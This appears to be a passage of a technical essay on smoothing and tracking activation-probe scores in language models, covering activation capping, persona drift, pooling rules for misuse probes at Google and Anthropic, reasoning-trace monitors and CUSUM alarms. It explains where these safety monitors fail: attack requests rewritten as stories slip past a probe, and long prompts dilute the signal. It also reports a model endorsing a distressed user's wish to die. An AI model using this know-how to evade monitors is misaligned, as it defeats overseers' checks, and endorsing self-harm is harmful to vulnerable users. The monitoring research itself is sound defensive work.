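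Lu and colleagues also tried to limit the drift by what they call activation capping. It uses the rule

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis and τ the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 3 and the activations have a score of 2, the rule adds one unit along the axis. If the score is 4, it changes nothing. With τ near the typical assistant value, applied to 8 layers of Qwen or 16 of Llama, capping cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards by assigning it a character) by nearly 60%. Scores on four benchmarks of general ability did not suffer. These were the best settings from a search over many, so the figure may be a little flattering.

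The researchers also replayed conversations that had gone badly, using the same user messages but with capping switched on. In one, the original Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. Capping needs no filter because it corrects each token using only that token's score. Noise in the score causes only a small unnecessary correction, whereas a false alarm would interrupt someone.

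### How fast personas move

The models moved at very different speeds in the paper's individual conversations. A jailbreak that cast Qwen as a broker of inside information moved it far from the assistant end in its first reply. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back over several turns, until it refused a harmful question in half of the repeated runs. Llama moved slowly throughout its conversation with the distressed user. An EMA with a small α would follow Llama's decline fairly well but would reflect Qwen's jump only after much of the harm was done. The average curves don't show these differences reliably, because many sudden drops at different turns average out to a gentle slope.

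Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the user's latest message, and much less on its previous position. A regression on the message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position but only 10% of the variance in the change since the previous reply. However, the latest message could predict the position well even if the position had built up gradually over the conversation. Therapy messages, for instance, are easy to recognise, and the model's position is low throughout therapy conversations. A high correlation between the scores of neighbouring turns would be similarly ambiguous, because users tend to stay on one subject. A regression on both the latest message and the previous position would be more informative.

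The persona looks less stable in longer coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models for persona drift in agentic coding sessions, the main one 9,643 steps long. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all, so a value of Q fitted to one model may be badly wrong for another. Context compaction, in which software replaces older text with a summary to save space, did not reliably reset the persona, evidently because the summary or the remaining text can preserve enough of it. A single "anchor" intervention largely restored the assistant's usual manner.

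It is also possible that drift levels off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured outputs instead of activations. At each turn, they compared a model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on the user's goal. The divergence fluctuated around a stable level. To estimate that level, they fitted

change = a + b × current divergence.

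When b is negative, large divergences tend to shrink, and the expected change is zero at a divergence of −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, that level was 20.4 normally and 17.6 when the researchers inserted reminders of the goal.

If internal states behave this way, the random walk is the wrong model for them. While readings are missing, the filter should move its estimate part of the way back to the usual level each turn, and its uncertainty should eventually stop growing. But a negative b is weak evidence for a pull towards equilibrium. Readings that scatter at random around a constant would also give a b of about −1, because an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one.

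### Showing the readings to users

In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) showed people readings of a chatbot's traits while they chatted with it. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, on scales from −1 to 1. The 246 participants first had a ten-minute chat with no display. For a second chat, the researchers randomly assigned them to no display, a static chart computed from the chatbot's instructions, or a chart that updated at every turn, showed each trait's history and flagged the largest change. Participants rated the traits before and after each chat, and the main outcome was the distance between their final ratings and the average probe scores.

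In the first chat, participants' predictions were off by 0.64 to 0.69 on average, depending on the chatbot's instructions. Talking to the model hadn't helped, since their predictions beforehand had been slightly closer to the initial scores. In the second chat, participants with either display had errors 0.36 standard deviations smaller than those without one, and errors were 0.32 smaller with the updating chart than with the static one. Only participants without a display became more confident in their ability to predict the model.

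The displays also improved predictions made before the second chat, by 0.49 standard deviations. But participants made these predictions with the chart in view, and the researchers measured accuracy against the initial scores shown on it. The later ratings required participants to combine readings from a whole conversation, as the researchers point out, but these were also scored against the probe. The study therefore shows that people can learn to agree with the probe, which isn't quite the same as predicting the model's behaviour. One participant ignored the chart, judged from the replies that the chatbot was "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the maximum for empathy, while the probe's average was −0.38. The researchers counted this as the participant's error, but the probe may have been wrong.

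The scores moved a lot from turn to turn, but some traits moved much more than others. In simulated chats, a single message written to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 or 0.69, depending on the chatbot's instructions, while one written to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06 or 0.14. The six traits should therefore not all share one value of Q.

A heavily smoothed score would lag behind such a jump, as one participant's chat shows. The empathy score started at +0.08, fell to −0.65 when the participant changed the subject to retirement savings, and averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns. Starting from +0.08, an EMA with α = 0.1 would have fallen only to +0.01 on the turn when the subject changed and to −0.31 nine turns later. With α = 1/3, it would have fallen to −0.16 on that turn and to −0.36 two turns later.

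Whether the smoothed figure is worse depends on what the score is meant to measure. The researchers take it at the last token of the user's message, before the model replies, and a question about retirement accounts gives the model little reason to be empathetic. The subject's effect on the score is useful for predicting the next reply, and smoothing delays it. But the same effect makes it harder to judge whether the model has become colder in general, and averaging won't remove it while the user stays on the same subject. An analyst could instead add the same neutral message to a copy of the conversation after every turn and score the activations there. Because the last message would always be the same, any change in the score would have to come from the earlier text.

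## Smoothing probe scores across a long input

A probe scores every token, so a single turn yields hundreds or thousands of scores. Martorell averaged them over the model's latest response, which is reasonable if the response is short and has the same mood throughout. Averaging works badly when the text is very long and only one sentence matters.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The request may be the whole prompt, or a few lines next to several code repositories in a prompt of around 900,000 tokens. In both cases, the probe has to turn all its token scores into one decision about whether to flag the input.

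### Last token, mean or maximum

Researchers call this step pooling. The simplest rules use the last token, the mean over all tokens, or the maximum. The last token can be enough because attention has brought in information from earlier tokens. But that information is compressed and filtered, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out, and pooling across positions can recover signals that no single position retains.

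The best rule for combining token scores depends on the task and on how the probe was built. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for recognising sentences on environmental matters, while the maximum worked best for social and governance matters. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), directions fitted to the last token always did worse when the researchers scored every token and kept the maximum.

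Taking the maximum probe score is suited to evidence that occupies only a few tokens of a long text. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used pooled probes to detect false claims in models' answers. For Mistral-Nemo, the maximum beat the mean by 8.1 AUROC points when answers were capped at 256 tokens and by 12.1 points when they were capped at 1,024. However, a production monitor needs a threshold that works for both short and long texts, and AUROC doesn't show whether one exists because it only compares scores within each test.

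### The EMA probe

The exponential moving average is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, introduced the EMA probe at Anthropic to detect requests for help with biological weapons. It works as follows:

1. For each training prompt, average the activations of all tokens and train a linear probe to tell harmful from harmless prompts.
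2. Apply the trained probe to every token of a new prompt separately.
3. Start the moving average at 0 and update it after each token with α = 0.5, which gives the new score and the old average equal weight.
4. Take the highest value that the average reaches anywhere in the prompt and compare it with a threshold.

Suppose one token scores 1 and all the others score 0. The moving average rises to 0.5 at that token and then falls to 0.25 and 0.125, so the final score, which is the highest average, is 0.5. If three tokens in a row score 1, the average rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, which is the final score. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe flags only the run of three. The maximum of the unsmoothed scores would be 1 in both cases. In a 1,000-token prompt, their mean would be 0.001 for the single token and 0.003 for the run.

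Cunningham and colleagues chose α = 0.5 because it did best in preliminary experiments. If the noise is independent from token to token, this α reduces the noise variance to a third, as a plain average of three tokens would. The EMA is also the steady-state Kalman filter for a random walk, but here the aim is to find a short passage, and with α = 0.5 the scores from before the passage lose almost all their weight within a few words.

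Anthropic's probe converts each token's score to a value between 0 and 1 before smoothing. Google's differs only in that it smooths the raw scores, which have no upper limit. A single token with a raw score of 20 would raise the average there by about 10, which might be enough to cross the threshold on its own.

In Anthropic's tests, the exponential moving average (EMA) probe clearly outperformed the mean probe. The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier, a language model that takes 0.6% as much compute to run as the main model. The EMA probe did better than a classifier that takes 2% as much compute as the main model and worse than one that takes 9%, while adding very little computation.

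### How length affects the errors

The mean fails on long inputs because it dilutes a brief signal. Suppose an attack request has 100 tokens that each score 1, and every other token scores 0. The mean is 0.1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only about 0.0001 in one of 900,000. A threshold low enough to catch the second prompt would also flag any harmless 1,000-token prompt with a single token that scores 1.

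A maximum doesn't dilute anything, but it gives every token a chance to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token has an independent probability p of scoring above the threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 in 100,000, this is 1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 99.99% for one of 900,000, so a threshold that is tolerable for short prompts is useless for long ones.

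Smoothing removes most of these errors if they are independent. In the earlier example, the EMA reaches 0.875 only if three tokens in a row score 1. With the same p, the chance of this anywhere in 900,000 tokens is about one in a billion. Real errors tend to cluster, because neighbouring tokens belong to the same passage. A harmless repository that contains a network scanner could produce dozens of high scores in a row, and an average over three tokens would hardly reduce them.

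More elaborate probes can also suffer from dilution. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, then computes a weighted average over the whole input. Kramár and colleagues show that it can do this one token at a time with the rule

new average = old average + β × (token value − old average),

where β is the new token's weight divided by the total weight so far. The rule is an EMA whose α changes at every token. Suppose a token from an attack request has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. After 1,000 ordinary tokens its β is 0.5, but after 900,000 it is only 0.001. The probe has found the right token and still barely responds to it.

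The newer designs in the Gemini study avoid this by taking a maximum. MultiMax has several heads, each with its own learned way of scoring tokens, and adds up the highest score from each. The design that the researchers selected for further tests computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest one. The weights within each window add up to one, so tokens outside the window can't dilute its average. This design builds on a rule from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which takes the maximum of plain rolling averages.

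### Results on short and long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on about 3,200 short examples and set every probe's threshold on short inputs. The tests included long prompts, made by adding code repositories to harmless coding requests or to requests for attacks. The table gives results for seven of the 16 classifiers. The researchers searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score.

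| Classifier | Short harmless inputs flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of linear scores | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| EMA of linear scores | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax, trained as an attention probe | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 21.9% |
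| Ten-token windows (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

On short inputs, the choice of pooling rule makes little difference. On long inputs, the mean misses nearly every attack, while the EMA catches nearly all of them but raises many more false alarms. The attention probe also fails by missing attacks, although the paper's text says it flags too many long inputs. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads had the highest false-alarm rate, flagging 1.1% of short harmless inputs and 82% of long ones.

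The ten-token windows produced far fewer false alarms than the EMA. This may be partly because they average over more tokens, but the selected probe also uses attention and a small neural network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the window. The researchers also trained an attention probe directly on long inputs. It missed only 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs, but the training cost 22 times as much.

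The EMA probe came 14th of the 16 classifiers by weighted error, just behind the mean probe. This ranking depends heavily on the weights. The researchers wanted almost never to flag ordinary users, so they gave false alarms on ordinary inputs a weight of 50. As a result, long harmless inputs account for 5.9 of the EMA probe's 8.6 points. The researchers also state a weight of 5 for each missed-attack rate, but the published totals match a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the EMA probe's error would be about 8.5% and the mean probe's 12.3%, putting the EMA probe ahead.

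The EMA probe's threshold was probably too low for long inputs. In a second analysis, the researchers gave missed attacks less weight, which raised the thresholds. The EMA probe then struck a much better balance on long inputs, flagging 4.2% of harmless ones and missing 4.8% of attacks. But it also missed 18% of short attacks instead of 11%. A threshold that rises with the length of the input might avoid some of these extra misses.

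The linear probe behind the EMA may also have been a poor one. The training settings suited larger probes, and on public classification tasks the study's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression in earlier work. The selected probe still beat the EMA probe in every resampled comparison in the study, so it is clearly the better choice under these conditions, but it is less clear how much of the gap comes from the smoothing rule.

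### Combining the probe with a language model

In a cascade, a language model checks the inputs whose probe scores are inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Inputs that score below the lower one pass, those that score above the upper one count as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest.

The selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier, because Gemini computes the activations anyway. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The best version sent few inputs to Flash, although the paper gives the share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Sending more inputs to Flash eventually raised the error, because the probe is sometimes right when Flash is wrong. The error bars are wide, so the exact ranking of these combinations is uncertain.

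Google has put misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. The researchers say their findings informed this deployment, but they don't say which design it uses. They also warn that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attack requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them. The EMA probe missed only 14%, which partly offsets its many false alarms.

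Anthropic has tested an EMA probe on production traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a system that monitors conversations while the model is answering, to stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. During training, they averaged the probe's scores over the latest 16 tokens. In use, they replaced this average with an EMA, which stores one number between tokens instead of 16 scores. An EMA would need α = 2/17, or about 0.12, to reduce independent noise as much as the 16-token average does, which is far more smoothing than α = 0.5.

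A monitor that works during an answer also needs different training. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. If two exchanges shared the same opening and only one turned harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm during that opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight in training to the tokens where the smoothed score was highest, so the probe could give the harmless opening a low score without much penalty. In tests on about 7,000 attempts to get around the safeguards, smoothing and this weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

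In the complete system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Their scores on attacks were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining them worked so well. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system requires about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the company's first system.

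### Topic and state

These probes mainly detect what a text is about. In the Gemini study, the training labels describe the user's request, and the probe reads the input before the model has answered. A prompt gets the same label whether the model is about to refuse or help, so the probe isn't trained to distinguish the two cases.

The EMA probe's false alarms are consistent with this. It flagged 1% of ordinary short prompts, but 17% of short harmless questions about security, such as requests to explain a famous data breach, and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The multi-turn test apparently had only 61 conversations, but the difference is too large to be chance. The selected probe flagged 11% of these conversations and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 20%, so a better classifier can partly separate security talk from attacks, though it is still classifying the request.

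That is what an input filter should do, but it makes the score a poor measure of a lasting state such as a persona or an intention. Suppose a user pastes in attack code at turn 2 and then talks about holidays for twenty turns. Neither the moving average nor the maximum estimates the model's state at turn 22. With α = 0.5, the moving average loses 99.9% of the code's effect within ten tokens, while the maximum over the session stays high until the end, whatever the model is doing by then.

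A probe for a lasting state would need training examples in which the state varies while the topic stays the same, such as the same security question answered by a model in its normal persona and in a malicious one. The probe's scores should then differ between the two personas even when the user messages are identical. Smoothing would also have to span turns, since an average over three tokens covers less than a sentence.

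## Following a model's state through a reasoning trace

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens in a single turn, and the model may change course several times. Pooling the probe scores into one number discards their order. For example, the highest score may not distinguish a model that considers a harmful answer and then rejects it from one that starts out cautious and ends up complying.

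Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tested whether changes in the scores over a reasoning trace help predict the final answer. They used the prompt and the trace to predict whether answers from seven open models would be harmful or, for mathematics problems, wrong. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters (one Llama, four Qwen3 and two Gemma 4). Reading the trace isn't always enough, because the trace and the answer differed in harmfulness in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

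### A reading at every token

The probe is a small neural network that converts each token's activations into a list of features. For each feature, it keeps the highest value so far:

m(t) = max(m(t−1), value at token t).

A linear classifier then turns the list of maxima into a score at every token. The score can fall even though the maxima can't, because some features are evidence against harm and have negative weights. A running maximum of the token scores could not fall. Suppose one feature has a weight of +1 and another −1. If the first reaches 3 early in the trace, the score is 3. If the second later reaches 2, the score drops to 1.

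Readings from single tokens were too erratic to follow, moving by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. They also predicted harmful answers poorly, with an average AUROC of 72.0%, compared with 92.5% for the maximum and 91.3% for the mean. Chrabąszcz and colleagues had reported in an earlier abstract that mean pooling was close to random, but in the revised study, which covers more models, it did almost as well as the maximum. Language models that read the trace as text and judged whether the answer would be harmful reached 66% to 88%.

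The researchers then described each sequence of readings by its volatility, its trend, the level it settled at and similar features. Some features compared the beginning, middle and end of the trace, and others measured the jump where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins. They trained a second classifier to predict the outcome from all of these features.

### What the trajectory adds

Four training sets for the probe, four test sets and seven models gave 112 combinations. In 34 of them, a single pooled prediction had an AUROC below 70%. The trajectory features improved all 34, by 21.7 points on average, but added little where the pooled prediction was already good.

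Some of this improvement requires no timing information. An AUROC below 50% means that the probe tends to rank harmful answers below harmless ones, and reversing its scores would correct that. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma on the Aegis dataset, the pooled probe scored 30.7%, so reversal alone would give 69.3%. A trajectory classifier trained on a different dataset, WildGuardMix, reached 80.2%, leaving about 11 points that the trajectory could account for. A classifier trained on Aegis reached 93.3%, but it had the advantage of labelled examples from the same source as the test data.

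Training on the models' own responses may account for more of the gain than the trajectory features do. On the WildGuard test set, the pooled probe averaged 91.8% across the seven models, and the trajectory classifier averaged 96.4%. A pooled probe trained on the models' own responses, without trajectory features, averaged 96.0%.

The weaker of those two pooled probes was trained on templates, which Chrabąszcz and colleagues recommend as an easier alternative to real traces. They insert texts from an existing labelled dataset into a fixed question about whether the concept is present, so nobody has to generate and label reasoning traces. For the Llama and Qwen models, max-pooled probes trained this way came within 3 points of probes trained on the models' own responses. For the two Gemma models they were 10 and 12 points worse, although mean pooling removed most of that gap. The trajectory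 classifier still needs real traces, because its features describe those traces.

Using the trajectory helped least on harmful answers that followed a harmless-looking trace, which are the hardest for a text monitor to catch. The pooled probe and the trajectory classifier each caught roughly 40% of these answers at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but not significantly.

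Where the trajectory settled mattered most for predicting harm, and the best predictors included the final reading and its ratio to the peak. For mathematics, the best predictors measured volatility, such as how often the trajectory crossed its own mean. Classifiers trained on six categories of problems in the MATH dataset improved predictions for the seventh by 6.3 points on average. They transferred less well between MATH and GSM8K, a dataset of arithmetic word problems, and produced no gain in either direction for the five Llama and Qwen models.

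In mathematics, the first 5% of the trace was enough for nearly the best performance. The researchers take this as a sign that instability appears almost immediately. It may instead reflect the problem's difficulty, because the model has had little opportunity to make a mistake that early, but the problem may already look hard. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tested a different monitor on only the hardest of MATH's five levels, which removes most of the variation in difficulty. Its AUROC was 0.500 (chance level) after 5% of the trace and 0.786 at the end. The models and signals also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

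### How a particle filter works

Trajectory features summarise a sequence of readings without modelling the state behind them. In *Reasoning as a Dynamical System*, Abbas models that state by assuming that reasoning switches between three hidden modes (normal, insight and backtrack). Each mode has its own linear rule for how a continuous quantity changes from step to step. This model, a switching linear dynamical system, combines the discrete states of a hidden Markov model with the continuous state of a Kalman filter.

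The combination makes an exact calculation impractical. The continuous estimate depends on which modes came before, and three modes over 20 steps allow 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible histories. A particle filter follows a sample of them:

1. Start with, say, 1,000 particles, each of which is a complete guess about the state, such as "normal mode, value 6".
2. Move every particle forward. Draw its next mode at random from the transition probabilities, then change its value by that mode's rule plus a random step.
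3. When a new reading arrives, weight each particle by how probable that reading would be if the guess were right.
4. Draw 1,000 new particles from the old ones, with chances proportional to the weights. Good guesses tend to multiply and bad ones to disappear.

The share of particles in backtrack mode is then the estimated probability that the model is backtracking. If the assumed rules are poor, several surprising readings in a row can leave no plausible particles. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reduces this risk by giving every particle some weight, however inaccurate its prediction. In *Rollout Roulette* (2025), each particle is instead a partial answer, and resampling selects which answers the model should continue.

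Abbas's filter samples only the modes. Once a particle's sequence of modes is fixed, its continuous value follows linear rules, so the Kalman formulas give the mean and variance exactly. Each particle stores a mode, a mean and a variance instead of a single guessed value. This is a Rao-Blackwellized particle filter. It has less random error than the basic version because less of the estimate depends on random sampling. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same approach in indoor robots, where particles represent the robot's path and Kalman updates maintain the map.

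The earlier example, with Q = 1 and R = 6, can show the difference from an EMA. Let the continuous value be the quality of a solution on a scale from 0 to 10, with a current estimate of 6. Normal mode leaves it unchanged on average, and backtrack mode lowers it by 3. After the particles move forward, 900 are in normal mode and predict 6, while 100 are in backtrack mode and predict 3. The next reading is 0. Its variance around each prediction is 3 + 6 = 9, so the weights are proportional to

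exp(−6²/18) = 0.135 for normal and exp(−3²/18) = 0.607 for backtrack.

The backtrack particles' share rises from 10% to 33%. With a gain of 1/3, the normal particles move to 4 and the backtrack particles move to 2, so the weighted average is 3.3. An EMA with the same gain would give 4.

The surprising reading also increases the uncertainty. Each particle has a variance of 2, and the disagreement between the two groups adds 0.33 × 0.67 × 2², or about 0.9, for a total of about 2.9. A steady Kalman filter would give a variance of 2 whatever the reading.

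### The reward-model experiment

Abbas's readings come from a process reward model, a separate model that scores each step of the written reasoning. The filter uses these scores to track how well the solution appears to be going, and never uses the reasoning model's activations. "Insight" and "backtrack" are names for patterns in the scores.

On GSM8K, the filter had an AUROC of 0.850, comparable to strong baselines. On the harder MATH problems, it was also competitive and had the highest area under the precision-recall curve of all the methods, at 0.607.

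The particle filter's clearest advantage was calibration. When a well-calibrated monitor gives solutions an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% of them are. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates. This error was 0.111 for the particle filter, 0.305 for the mean of the reward scores and 0.311 for an exponential moving average. When used for early stopping, the filter made its final prediction 12% of steps early on average, with no loss of accuracy.

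### Switching in the activations

*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) applied a switching model to activations, taking one reading per sentence. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) used a related method to compare reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their base models.

One study recorded the activations at the last token of each sentence and trained an encoder to compress them so that neighbouring sentences in a trace are close together. It then fitted a switching linear model to the compressed sequence. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which state each sentence belongs to and refitting each state's linear rule and the probabilities of switching between states. The procedure uses later sentences to classify earlier ones, which a live monitor can't do.

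The states partly matched recognisable stages of reasoning. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, one state contained 78% of the sentences that another language model labelled as dealing with uncertainty and 68% of those it labelled as checking earlier work.

The evidence for persistence is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Averaged over four datasets, the probability of staying in the same state rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in the Llama pair and from 0.74 to 0.79 in the 32-billion-parameter pair, but hardly changed in the other two. Transitions moved further from random switching in all four pairs. The increase in persistence looked much larger when the researchers fixed the number of states at five and kept only GSM8K problems that both models had solved. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair, the average stay in a state then rose from 2.9 to 8.7 sentences.

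Harrasse and colleagues prove that splitting one state into two identical copies can lower the measured persistence without changing the fit, because movements between the copies count as switches. Persistence therefore isn't well defined if the fitted model has too many states.

Shuffling the sentences removed the switching model's advantage over a single linear rule, so their order matters. With the sentences in order, the advantage was a modest 0.04 to 0.12 in R² (the share of variance that the predictions explain) on GSM8K and MATH-500. It was larger for the base model than for the reasoning model in all six comparisons, so these results are not evidence that reasoning training makes switching more important for predicting the next activation.

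The paper presents two interventions as causal evidence. In the first, the researchers assigned the fitted rules to the wrong states, and the predictions got worse. This test changes only the statistical model, so it shows that the state labels help with prediction, but not that the states affect the reasoning.

The other intervention acted on the base model. Every 20 tokens, the researchers compared its activations with the reasoning model's states, looked up the most likely next state and steered the activations towards it. They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, it solved 22% to 60% of them at least once in eight attempts, depending on the model and dataset.

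The unsteered score is 0% by construction, which exaggerates the effect of steering. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and it would then have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight new attempts. The steered scores should be compared with new unsteered attempts and with equally large pushes in random directions. Without these comparisons, the result is encouraging but doesn't confirm that the inferred states control the reasoning.

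Harrasse and colleagues also used the states to choose among four partly finished traces. In 11 of 12 settings, this was more accurate than generating several answers and taking the most common one, a standard method. The average gain across all 12 settings was 4.5 points. Their selection score combined the states with other measures of quality, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from tracking the states.

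### Is the filter better than an EMA?

Song and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. Their filter has two hidden states, one for reasoning likely to end in a correct answer and one for reasoning that isn't, and it updates the probability of each as a hidden Markov model does. They measured how good the probabilities were with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one).

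The table compares a filter that uses a single numerical score with one that uses phrases in the trace, such as those that suggest self-correction. Positive ranking figures mean a higher AUROC than the best standard baseline.

| Problems and model | Single score: ranking | Single score: Brier change from EMA | Phrases: ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 Level 5, DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | +0.017 | −0.156 | +0.110 |
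| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | −0.007 | −0.010 | +0.056 |
| RIMO-N (olympiad problems), DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | −0.043 | −0.163 | +0.030 |
| AIME 2025 (competition problems), DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | −0.107 | −0.182 | −0.004 |
| MATH-500 Level 5, Qwen3 14B | −0.024 | −0.123 | −0.021 |

In all nine settings in the main results, the single-score filter had a better Brier score than the EMA, but in eight of them it ranked traces worse than the best standard baseline did. Most of the improvement in ranking came from richer readings, so an analyst who wants to know which traces are most likely to fail should look for a better signal before replacing the EMA.

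Better probabilities are a stronger reason to use a filter, but a simpler method may also provide them. Song and colleagues also tested the latest score alone, using other traces to convert it to a probability, and the filter did not reliably beat it. An analyst can convert an EMA in the same way. If 60% of solutions with an EMA near 0.9 are correct, the analyst can report 0.6 instead. An increasing conversion doesn't change the ranking, so the AUC stays the same. If Abbas's EMA used raw reward scores, this correction might remove much of the gap between 0.311 and 0.111, though it requires some traces with known outcomes.

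The best theoretical argument for the particle filter is that it can follow abrupt switches, as the example with a reading of 0 shows. But predicting whether the final answer is correct doesn't test how well a method detects a switch. Experimenters would need traces in which they know when the model changed course. They could then compare how many steps each method takes to detect the change at the same rate of false alarms.

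For the steering experiment, Harrasse and colleagues had to identify the state while the model was writing. They did this without a filter, by assigning the current activations to the nearest state and ignoring all earlier readings. If a single reading of the activations is reliable enough for that, an EMA or a particle filter has little noise to remove.

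## Alarms that add up evidence across turns

Even with an estimate of a model's state, an operator has to decide whether the latest readings are far enough from normal to stop the session or call a reviewer. Statisticians call this problem change detection, and one of their standard tools for it is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection.

CUSUM keeps a running total G, which starts at 0 and follows the rule

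G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + evidence(t) − baseline).

The detector raises an alarm when the running total, G, reaches a threshold. The evidence can be a probe score, a rating or anything else that rises when the suspected change has happened. The baseline is set a little above the normal average, so most turns in an ordinary session lower the total. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps G from becoming negative. Otherwise, fifty quiet turns would make G so negative that evidence of a real change would have to cancel the deficit before it could trigger the alarm.

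Suppose an impulsivity probe's scores normally have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the baseline is 0.5. At turn 21 the model becomes more impulsive and the mean rises to 1. Ignoring noise, each turn now adds 0.5 to G, so G reaches a threshold of 4 at turn 28, the eighth turn of the change. A single score of 1 would be unremarkable, since about one ordinary turn in six scores at least that high.

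The baseline in this example is halfway between the normal score and the raised one. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, describes this as the usual choice. The chapter also works through 15 random readings whose mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. No reading is more than 3 standard deviations from normal, but CUSUM with a threshold of 5 raises an alarm at the twelfth. G had been above zero since the second reading, so the time it rose above zero was a poor guide to when the change began.

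### Delay and false alarms

SAS, a statistical software company, publishes average waiting times for CUSUM alarms with independent, normally distributed readings. The figures below are for a baseline 0.5 standard deviations (SD) above the normal average.

| Threshold (SD) | Turns until a false alarm | Turns to detect a rise of 1 SD | Turns to detect a rise of 0.5 SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 39 | 4.5 | 10 |
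| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 17 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 27 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 38 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 51 |

Raising the threshold by 1 delays the detection of a 1-SD rise by two turns but makes false alarms nearly three times as rare. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) gives the general rule that as the threshold rises, the time between false alarms grows exponentially and the delay only linearly. Small changes remain hard to detect. A rise of 0.5 SD only brings the average score up to the baseline, so G can reach the threshold only through noise.

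A rate of one false alarm in 335 turns would affect roughly 8% of ordinary 30-turn sessions. An operator with a thousand such sessions a day would have about 80 false alarms to check.

In the textbook chapter, an alarm that fires on any single reading more than 3 SD from normal takes 44 readings on average to detect a 1-SD change. A CUSUM with fewer false alarms takes 10.4. For a 3-SD jump, the single-reading alarm is slightly faster, at 2.0 readings instead of 2.6. An alarm on an exponential moving average with α = 0.2 performs almost exactly like CUSUM, so an analyst who already has a moving average gains little by switching to CUSUM.

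### When the readings are correlated

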